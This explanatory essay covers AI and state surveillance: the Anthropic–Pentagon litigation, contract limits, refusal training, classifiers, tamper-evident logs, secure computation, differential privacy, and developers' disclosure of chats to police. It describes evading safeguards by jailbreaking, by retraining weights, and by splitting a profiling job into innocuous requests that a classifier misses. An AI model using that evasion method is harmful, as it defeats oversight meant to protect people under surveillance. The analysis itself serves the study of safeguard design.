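In March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, while leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. Her August ruling made that decision final on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an open disagreement over contract terms does not make a supplier a potential saboteur. Anthropic lost only one main claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers.

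The Pentagon's reasons had changed during the case. In his four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it has no such "kill switch", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin observed that many defence suppliers could do the same with an update, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. The Pentagon had also skipped a required discussion of milder measures. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

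The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The decision depended largely on whether the 2018 law requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reasoning. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that to "manipulate" a system can mean to control it skilfully, and that to "deny" its operation can mean to decline to allow something. A supplier's actions could therefore make it a risk regardless of its reasons.

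The majority also found that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model is compatible with this, because Anthropic trains the model to refuse some tasks before delivering it.

The two courts disagree more directly about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Lin found that the Pentagon was making a public example of a critic. She had more direct evidence of retaliation because she was also reviewing public orders in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology.

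Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, arguing that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection is serious because nearly every software licence forbids something. The majority's approach makes more sense to those who think judges should rarely second-guess the military about its own systems, particularly in wartime. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion, citing "an active military conflict".

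On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling still matters for Anthropic's other business, because she rejected both the ban across all federal agencies and Hegseth's order that contractors cut every commercial tie with the company.

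### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and the defence secretary, not Anthropic, should make military decisions. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the president and the secretary must balance the risks of a new technology.

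Another argument against these restrictions is practical. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called when it needed one. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses. Honest people can disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance", and the Pentagon would not want a supplier to settle the question during an investigation.

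Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and says it has never objected to a particular operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Anthropic defends its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address". If so, a rule allowing any lawful use would permit many things that legislators never considered, such as asking a model to profile everyone in a purchased database. Gaps in US rules on purchased data and on searches that don't name anyone give this argument considerable support.

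The Pentagon reasonably answers that Congress should fix the law if it is out of date. But that could take years, and in the meantime a company does not have to sell a product for a use it thinks is dangerous. The Pentagon's arguments seem to me strong reasons to buy from another supplier, but much weaker reasons to punish Anthropic, which had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

The two sides may also have been closer on surveillance than their public statements suggested. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's sentence about purchased data within days of rejecting Anthropic's terms, and Michael thought a deal with Anthropic was near. The Pentagon was apparently willing to accept some limits beyond the law, at least if it did not think they gave a supplier a veto.

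### What a contract can achieve when the customer can leave

A developer's restriction lasts only if the customer would rather accept it than find another supplier. Suppose a government can choose between eight equally good suppliers, and each has an 80% chance of insisting on a ban on profiling purchased data. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight insist is:

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

So there is an 83% chance that at least one supplier will drop the ban, and the government needs only one. In reality, suppliers watch each other, so the ban could be more likely to survive if they support one another, or less likely if they compete for the contract.

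A developer has more bargaining power when it offers something its rivals can't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defending computer systems against attack. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA soon began using it, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. But the government may instead compel a supplier it can't replace, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

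The government can also make refusal expensive. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the government's measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Lin's rulings prevented much of that loss. Another supplier might still decide that a restriction is not worth the risk, especially if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands.

The contracts are also hard to enforce. A developer can end the contract if the government breaks it, but it has to find out first. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. OpenAI's contract would be easier to enforce if its cloud arrangement works as the company describes. The people under surveillance would probably never learn of a breach,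 and in most cases could not sue over a contract they had not signed.

A contract can still do some good. OpenAI's sentence about purchased data is clearer than the law, which helps officials who want to obey the rules. A Pentagon lawyer could cite it to object to a search. If the Pentagon switched suppliers to escape the restriction, Congress or the press might also notice, though perhaps not if the system ran on a classified network.

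The restriction would be much harder to avoid if it applied to every supplier, because an officer could not escape it by choosing a different model. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. The Pentagon could go further and put the sentence about purchased data into all its AI contracts, as Hegseth did with "any lawful use", though a later secretary could remove the sentence with another memo.

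## Building limits into the system a government uses

A contract can forbid a use without preventing it. Engineers can build some limits into the system itself, so that a forbidden search fails or at least leaves a record. How well these limits protect the people whose data an agency holds depends mainly on who operates them.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | What it can stop | Who can switch it off |
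|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer, before delivery | Requests that look like surveillance | Developer, or an agency that has the weights |
| Automated request checks | Whoever runs the servers | Suspicious requests or patterns of requests | Whoever runs the servers |
| Hosting by the developer | Developer and its cloud supplier | Removal of the first two safeguards | Developer, or an agency that changes supplier |
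| Developer's cleared staff | Developer | Misuse that they see and recognise | Government, by withdrawing clearance or access |
| Tamper-evident log | Agency, with an outside inspector | Secret changes to the record of searches | Agency, though the inspector would notice the gap |

### Refusals and automated checks

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on examples. Its staff collect requests the model should refuse, which might include listing everyone in a file who opposes the president, and similar requests it should answer, such as listing everyone whose permit has expired. Training then adjusts the model's weights until it usually responds as they want. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to rank targets for drone strikes when The Intercept asked it to. Because the refusals are in the weights, they still work on a network with no outside connection.

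Refusals can also block legitimate work, which may be why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request (jailbreaking), and an agency that has a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse.

Even a model that reliably refuses to take part in abuse may lack the information to recognise it. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, imagines a tax agency that has replaced its staff with AI agents (Barak, 2026, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*). Each agent could behave properly without detecting that its bosses had chosen the person it was auditing for political reasons. A human auditor who reads the news and talks to colleagues might notice that this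 month's cases all involve opposition donors.

Automated checks use a second model, called a classifier, to scan each request and often the answer too. It scores how likely the request is to break a rule, and the system can then block the request or alert a person. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, so the monitor protects people only if someone in the government reads them. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings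 at the government's request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

A classifier also needs a definition of what to look for. OpenAI's July 2026 principles define mass domestic surveillance to include unauthorised or unconstrained analysis, as well as collection. The definition also covers inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. But as Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, the government has long maintained that only collecting data counts as surveillance. A classifier built on OpenAI's definition might therefore block searches that Pentagon lawyers think the contract allows.

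Part of OpenAI's definition also depends on what happens after the model answers. An office might ask which people in a file are Muslim so that it can provide prayer rooms or so that it can deny them security clearances, and the wording of the request could be the same in both cases.

### What OpenAI's engineers could see

OpenAI has published the most detailed description of safeguards for a classified deployment. The deployment is cloud-only and includes a "safety stack", OpenAI's name for the protections around the model, such as classifiers. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits.

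Hosting matters most because the other safeguards depend on it. If the Pentagon had the weights, it could run the model without the classifiers or remove the refusals. While OpenAI runs the model, it can update the classifiers or cut off a user. Its legal right to end the whole service is less certain. A reader's comment on Barak's essay quoted Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, who said that contractors generally can't terminate a contract because the government has broken it. Some types of agreement give contractors more room to terminate, and OpenAI says it could terminate this one.

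OpenAI has said much less about what its staff can read. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained what its safety stack was or how its experts could oversee a department with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies the company's July principles to its existing Pentagon work. Under those principles, OpenAI's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. This is compatible with its earlier promise if the classifiers check every request and staff see only some of the results, but OpenAI would then be relying on the classifiers to recognise surveillance.

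The number of requests to review is probably manageable. Suppose 50,000 people each send the system 20 requests a day, or a million in total. If the classifier flags one in a thousand and a reviewer spends six minutes on each flagged request, the work would take 100 hours a day and need about 13 full-time reviewers.

The reviewers would find it harder to judge what they saw. A security clearance doesn't entitle someone to see everything at that level, because the government also decides who needs to know. An engineer might see a request to summarise 40 messages without learning who wrote them, why an officer chose those people or what will happen to the summary. An engineer who recognised abuse could report it to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. But the engineer could not describe it to OpenAI executives who lacked the right clearance, so the people who could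 end the contract might never hear the evidence.

The government has good reason to restrict which outsiders can read classified requests, since each one could leak them or become a target for foreign spies. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. Cleared staff can help a willing customer avoid mistakes, but they offer much weaker protection against one that wants to hide something.

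### A surveillance job in harmless pieces

An agency can also avoid showing the model anything suspicious. Suppose an office has the messages of 2,000 people and wants to know who organises protests in a city. If it asked the model directly, the model might refuse, so it divides the job:

1. It asks for a five-line summary of each person's messages, which takes 2,000 requests.
2. It asks the model to turn each summary into a table of meetings, dates and places, which takes another 2,000.
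3. It uses an ordinary spreadsheet to find the people who attended the most meetings in common.

None of the 4,000 requests needs to mention a protest. Each looks like work that a visa office or complaints department might do, and the step that would reveal their purpose happens in a spreadsheet the classifier has no access to.

Barak argues that safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because anyone attempting it has to get past them many times. This is a strong argument if each request gives the classifier some clue. Even with only a 0.1% chance of catching each of the 4,000 requests, and assuming the chances are independent, it would probably catch at least one:

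1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

But flags are useful only if the classifier flags surveillance requests at a higher rate than ordinary ones. In the earlier example, it flagged one ordinary request in a thousand, or 1,000 a day. If it flags the office's requests at the same rate, it will add about four flags to those 1,000, and a reviewer will have no reason to investigate those four.

A commenter on Barak's essay argued that surveillance could be "simply indistinguishable from innocuous use" and might be visible only in large-scale patterns. The commenter thought even 50% confidence that OpenAI could stop a Pentagon acting in bad faith would be a big stretch. Barak agreed that surveillance would need different methods from those OpenAI uses for biological and cyber risks, but thought the same general process of testing and improving safeguards would work. He was also glad that the contract excluded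 intelligence agencies for now, because their ordinary work might be harder to distinguish from abuse.

A better check would look at many requests together. For example, it could count how many different people one office asked about in a month and alert a reviewer when the number jumped. The office in the example would stand out unless it already vetted thousands of job applicants every month. The office could also spread its requests over many accounts, so the check would have to connect those accounts.

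Such a check has to store requests, or at least a record of whom they concern. Several commenters assumed that OpenAI's classified deployment keeps no data, which OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its announcement. Barak replied that the problem was real but familiar from other risks. Storing the requests would create another sensitive file about the same people, so someone would have to limit who could search it.

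### Logs that an outsider can check

An ordinary log is only as reliable as the people who can edit it. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same one. The code for each new entry also depends on the code before it:

codeₙ = hash(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

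If an official later deletes the record of a search, that entry's code and every later code stop matching. The agency could recalculate the codes to hide the deletion, so an outside inspector should keep a copy of each day's final code. The inspector doesn't need to see the entries to do this, which makes the method practical for classified work. An inspector with security clearance can read the entries later and confirm that nobody has changed them.

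The log can't prove that its entries were true when written. An officer looking up a former partner can type "fraud inquiry" as the reason. The log also can't record searches made outside the system, such as on a copy of the data on a laptop. The inspector therefore needs the power to compare the log with case files and to find out where else the agency keeps its data.

OpenAI has committed in principle to something similar. It says high-risk deployments should let government oversight officials with enough authority, expertise and access see how an agency uses the technology, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. This makes public inspectors, rather than OpenAI, mainly responsible for oversight, which seems right because inspectors can demand the case files that explain a search. But they may be unable to act on what they find if they answer to the head of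 the agency.

### Answering a question without handing over the data

All these safeguards leave the agency with a large file about people and try to control how the agency uses it. Another approach is to give the agency only the answer it needs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the general aim structured transparency, meaning that a system should enforce rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

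They divide the aim into five parts:

- Input privacy means that people can process information without seeing it.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the answer to the underlying data.
- Input verification shows that the data came from a trusted source.
- Output verification shows that the system carried out the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance determines who can change the rules.

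Three problems explain why governments so often collect more data than they need. Once an agency has a copy of some data, the previous holder has no technical way to limit how the agency uses it. The useful part of a record is also hard to separate from the rest, so people may show a whole driving licence just to prove their age. Finally, appointing an overseer creates another person who can misuse the data. Newer tools could reduce this last problem by letting an auditor run a specific test, such as a search for patterns of fraud, and see only the result.

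The simplest way to apply the idea is a purpose-limited query. The agency can only send questions from an approved list, not browse the database. A licensing office might ask whether a driver is over 21 and get "yes" or "no" instead of a date of birth. This needs no advanced mathematics. However, whoever runs the database can still see everything in it and can add questions to the list.

### Secure computation

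Secure computation lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. In one version, each organisation splits every number into random-looking pieces and sends the pieces to different servers. Suppose someone earns $700 from one job and $150 from another, and three servers have to add the two amounts. All calculations drop everything above the last three digits:

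| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 512 | 934 | 254 | 1,700 → 700 |
| Second job | 88 | 640 | 422 | 1,150 → 150 |
| Sum on each server | 600 | 574 | 676 | 1,850 → 850 |

Server A sees only 512 and 88, which reveal nothing about the person's pay. Each server adds its own two pieces, and combining the three sums gives the total of $850. Checking whether the total exceeds a limit takes more steps, in which the servers exchange messages. The method fails if all three operators secretly combine their pieces, so they should be organisations that are unlikely to collude.

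Estonia tested secure computation on real government data in 2015. Analysts used it to link and analyse about ten million tax records and half a million education records, without seeing any individual's records, to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time. This is good evidence that the method can handle national datasets, but the analysts wanted statistics, whereas an agency looking for fraud eventually needs names. Estonian researchers also built a prototype that checked companies' invoices for value-added tax fraud without revealing the invoices to the tax office.

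Speed is the usual drawback. Trask and colleagues note that a related method, which calculates directly on encrypted data, needs heavy computing even for fairly simple tasks. Splitting the data needs less computing but sends more messages between servers. Adding and comparing numbers this way is practical, but running a large language model would take far more resources. Confidential computing, which relies on protected hardware, is usually faster.

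### Differential privacy

Secure computation hides the data but not the answer, and an answer can reveal a lot. If an office publishes the number of people in a town who committed benefit fraud, and publishes it again after one person moves away, a fall from 130 to 129 identifies that person. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a controlled amount of random noise. A method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ by one person, and for any result:

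probability of the result with the person ≤ e^ε × probability without the person

The lower the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the office can draw its noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution. The average size of that noise is 1 ÷ ε.

With ε at 0.5, the average error is 2, and 95% of published counts are within 6 of the truth. The office might publish 133 instead of 130, which is accurate enough for planning. The published count can raise the odds that a particular person is in the group by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. A neighbour who already thought there was a 10% chance that Maria had committed fraud could reach about 15%, even if the neighbour knew about everyone else in the town.

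The protection weakens as the office answers more questions, because the values of ε add up. If it answered the same question 20 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and get close to the truth. The total ε would be 10, and the neighbour's 10% could rise to more than 99.9%. A system therefore needs a limit on its total ε, and someone must be able to stop it from answering when it reaches that limit.

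Governments use differential privacy, but sometimes with weak settings. The US Census Bureau set a total ε of about 19.6 for the population figures that states used to redraw electoral districts after 2020. The bureau spread this total across many statistics, so the protection in practice is probably much better than the formula's worst case. Critics still complained that the noise made figures for small places less accurate.

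Differential privacy protects people from those who read the published results, but not from the office that holds the original file. It can't identify a particular suspect, because it makes the results depend very little on any one person. An agency can use it to learn where fraud is common, but needs another method to find out who committed it.

### A benefits-fraud check

These methods can work together. Suppose a benefits office wants to find which of its million claimants earn much more than they declare. The tax office has records of what employers pay them. The easiest approach would be to copy the tax file to the benefits office and let staff search it with a language model, but a more limited system could identify the same claimants.

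| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fields admitted | A code for each person, the months claimed, declared earnings and monthly pay |
| Fields excluded | Addresses, health, family, bank transactions, messages and location |
| Queries allowed | Whose pay exceeded their declared earnings by over $500 a month for three months, and how many such people live in each region |
| Naming a person | One benefits official and one outside reviewer must both approve |
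| Deletion | Data from the comparison after 24 hours, rejected matches after 30 days, cases closed without action after 90 days |
| Log | Each query, the number of people compared, matches, approvals, names released, outcomes and deletions |

An independent data office replaces each national identity number with a code and keeps the only key that can reverse it. The benefits, tax and data offices each run one server, and the three servers use secure computation to compare earnings. They produce a list of codes and release only the pay figures that the two reviewers need for those codes. If both reviewers approve, the data office turns the code into a name. The regional counts include noise, so the benefits office can publish them.

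The comparison doesn't need a language model because it involves only numbers. A model could later help staff read a claimant's explanation, one file at a time.

Suppose that 10,000 claimants have undeclared earnings, and that the comparison finds 90% of them. It also wrongly picks out 0.5% of everyone else, perhaps because an employer paid several months' wages late:

genuine cases = 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

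innocent people = 990,000 × 0.005 = 4,950

If the reviewers keep all the genuine cases and reject 4,000 of the innocent ones, the data office releases 9,950 names. About one in ten of these people has done nothing wrong, so the benefits office should ask for an explanation before it stops anyone's payments.

An inspector can use the log to check that the number of names released equals the number approved, that nobody added a field and that deletions happened on time. The inspector can also see how many named people turned out to be innocent. The Small Business Administration has not published the equivalent figure for its work with Palantir.

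To judge whether this expands surveillance, suppose inspectors used to choose 20,000 claims a year and spend an hour reading each complete file, at $50 an hour.

The number of people covered rises from 20,000 to a million, but officials learn less about people. They used to read 20,000 complete files under people's names, and now they read the pay figures behind 13,950 codes and learn 9,950 names. All they learn about everyone else is that the comparison did not select them.

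The cost per person falls steeply. If the system costs $500,000 a year and the reviewers spend a total of 20 minutes on each match, the review costs about $232,500:

cost per person = $732,500 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.73

This is nearly 70 times cheaper than the old $50, so the design expands surveillance on two of the three measures. But it seems much easier to defend than copying the whole tax file, because the low price applies to only one question. To also find out which claimants had moved in with a partner, the office would need new fields and a new query, and both would be recorded in the log. Adding a question therefore deserves more scrutiny than any single search.

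### When the agency can remove the safeguards

An agency that runs the system can switch off its limits. It can delete the list of approved queries, raise ε or stop sending codes to the inspector. A minister who wants names quickly may see the limits as an obstacle, and staff who object to removing them may lose their jobs.

One reply is to give someone else control of part of the system. In the benefits design, the office can't name anyone without the data office's key. The key could also be split between a court, an auditor and the data office so that any two could use it together. No single organisation could then release names, and losing one part of the key would not stop the system. Trask and colleagues consider such shared control a major advantage of secure computation because it doesn't rely only on the threat of punishment.

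Outside key-holders help only if the agency doesn't already have the data in readable form. The benefits office needs the key-holders because the tax office holds half of the information. A police department that has bought location records for 400,000 phones has a complete copy, and can search it on another computer without anyone's key. Keeping data in separate agencies can also fail, as it did when the IRS gave taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

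The law would therefore have to require the safeguards and forbid ways around them. For the benefits office, it could make the limited system the only legal way to compare the two sets of records, give the inspector access to every log, and cancel any penalty that relied on a search made outside that system. A later legislature could repeal such a law, but only in public, whereas an official can change a setting without anyone noticing. OpenAI and Barak both support legislation in this area. When a commenter asked what would stop the Pentagon from switching to another supplier or an open model, Barak replied that the law should catch up with AI.

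Even a good law depends on someone being able to find out when an agency breaks it. A claimant who loses a payment knows something has happened and can ask a court to examine the log. But an intelligence agency usually doesn't notify the people it profiles, so any challenge would have to start with the inspector.

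## Keeping users' conversations out of government files

People who talk to a chatbot create a record about themselves that is often franker than anything a government agency holds. They ask about a rash, a debt or a visa, and the developer usually stores both the question and the reply. A government can ask the developer for the conversation instead of buying or inferring the information. Sometimes the developer sends it to the police without being asked.

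### The path of a conversation

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the app encrypts it in transit, but OpenAI's servers decrypt it so the model can process it. The servers save the exchange in the user's history, and automated systems scan it for signs of violence and other prohibited uses. Staff read the conversations that these systems flag. If the user deletes the conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if it flags them as breaking its rules and, since 2025, for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them.

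| Stage | What a state could get | How |
|---|---|---|
| User's phone | Whatever the app or a backup keeps | Warrant to search the phone |
| Account records | Name, email address, payment details | Subpoena or court order |
| Chat history | Questions and replies | Warrant or emergency request |
| Safety review | Flagged conversations | Warrant, emergency request or the developer's own report |
| Deleted chats awaiting erasure | Whatever the developer has not yet erased | Preservation request, then a warrant |

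Under OpenAI's rules for requests from US agencies (OpenAI, 2026), an agency can ask for data without a court's approval in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but it must explain why it has no time to get approval, and OpenAI can refuse. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for a warrant. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or a warning would be dangerous. Anthropic has similar rules.

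The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that protects the contents of electronic messages, gives some support to the developers' insistence on a warrant for conversations. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that both prompts and replies count as contents, since courts have long treated search engine queries that way. Federal agents seem to agree, because they cited the Act when they applied for the first known warrant for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied a template. xAI's policy is less clear than OpenAI's. It asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves room to hand over conversations on a subpoena.

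### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and reported 309 for the same months of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received only 22 in the second half of 2025, plus seven requests to preserve data.

| Developer and period | Account data | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
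| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

The numbers in brackets show how many requests led the developer to disclose data. OpenAI's page does not give this number for 2026. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed conversations in response to 83% of the requests for them, covering 84 accounts, but it granted only one emergency request in ten. The low rate for emergency requests suggests that OpenAI checks them before disclosing data.

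Government requests to OpenAI grew elevenfold in 18 months, far faster than its user base, but they still affect a tiny share of users. The count is also incomplete, because US law delays the reporting of national security orders and limits it to broad ranges. Anthropic, for example, can say only that it received between 0 and 99 such orders in 2024.

US companies must report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and these unrequested reports are by far the largest flow of user data to the authorities. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request, though one user or image can generate several reports. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which OpenAI says reviews them and passes them to the police. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports, mostly because an upload matched a database of known images. Few people object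 to this kind of detection, partly because a match with a known image leaves little to interpret, but a conversation about violence is much harder to judge.

### Warrants that start with a prompt

Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, revealed that investigators had sought ChatGPT user data to identify the administrator of several child abuse websites. While chatting with an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, the administrator had mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators asked OpenAI to find the matching account, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. The prompts themselves appeared unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

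Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thinks this warrant was properly drawn. It covered whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two long, distinctive replies, so it was very unlikely to identify the wrong person. She worries about future warrants, because if OpenAI can find one account by its prompts, it can probably list every account that asked about a particular address, protest or abortion clinic. She calls a demand for such a list a "reverse prompt warrant", by analogy with the location warrants that named a place instead of a suspect.

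OpenAI's policy partly protects users because it requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns. But a judge could order OpenAI to comply with a broader request, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on location warrants did not settle what police may ask of an AI company. Google's experience suggests that a technical change is more reliable than a policy. Location warrants grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received, and they became useless only when Google stopped storing location data centrally.

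The other well-known case was more conventional because the FBI already knew whose account it wanted. In January 2026 it got a warrant for a stalking suspect's conversations with Grok, and xAI handed over the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman resembling the victim, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. Few people would want xAI to have refused, and a system that stored nothing would have left the victim without this evidence.

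### When deleting a chat did not delete it

A court can also make a developer keep what users have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might erase the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumer accounts and most software developers' traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from retaining their data.

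The order did not give the publishers or the government access to the preserved chats, and OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open them. When a user objected that the order amounted to mass surveillance, Wang rejected the comparison. She was right that a court preserving evidence for a lawsuit is not watching anyone. But the order preserved chats that users thought they had deleted, and the government could in principle have obtained them with a warrant.

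OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to retain much of what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million older conversations with identifying details removed. This step protects most people, but as with the interviews that models re-identified, removing names doesn't help much when someone has described an unusual job and a small town. Civil litigants can also seek a particular user's records, and OpenAI (2026) says it will notify the user first where it legally can.

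### Reports to the police

Developers can also report a user on their own initiative. In mid-2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for violent content. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user, but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, said the company had loosened its reporting criteria months earlier and would now report Van Rootselaar's original account. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a method and a time in the conversation. She also said Van Rootselaar had got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the name. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026)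 reports that the minister then wanted OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to a smaller team for deeper investigation. Mental health experts advise on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

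OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every four million of the 800 million weekly users it had in late 2025. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests, or whether the total had risen. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

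OpenAI cites as a success the case of a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the police held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. Intervening seems plainly right if the account is accurate. But his lawyer, who denies his guilt, says OpenAI supplied only what the farmer typed and not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it is hard to tell whether he was planning a crime or writing dark fiction.

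Anthropic appears to follow a similar procedure. In October 2026, police arrested a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). According to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), the arrest report describes an automated flag, a human review and then a call to the police, though Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case.

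McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that Canada's proposed law would require chatbot companies to publish any procedure they have for alerting the police and how often they use it. The bill would not require them to report anyone. Critics in The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* still expect it to encourage companies to report users, which would give police private chats they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) reports that Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, considers a duty to report every suspicion "just not workable".

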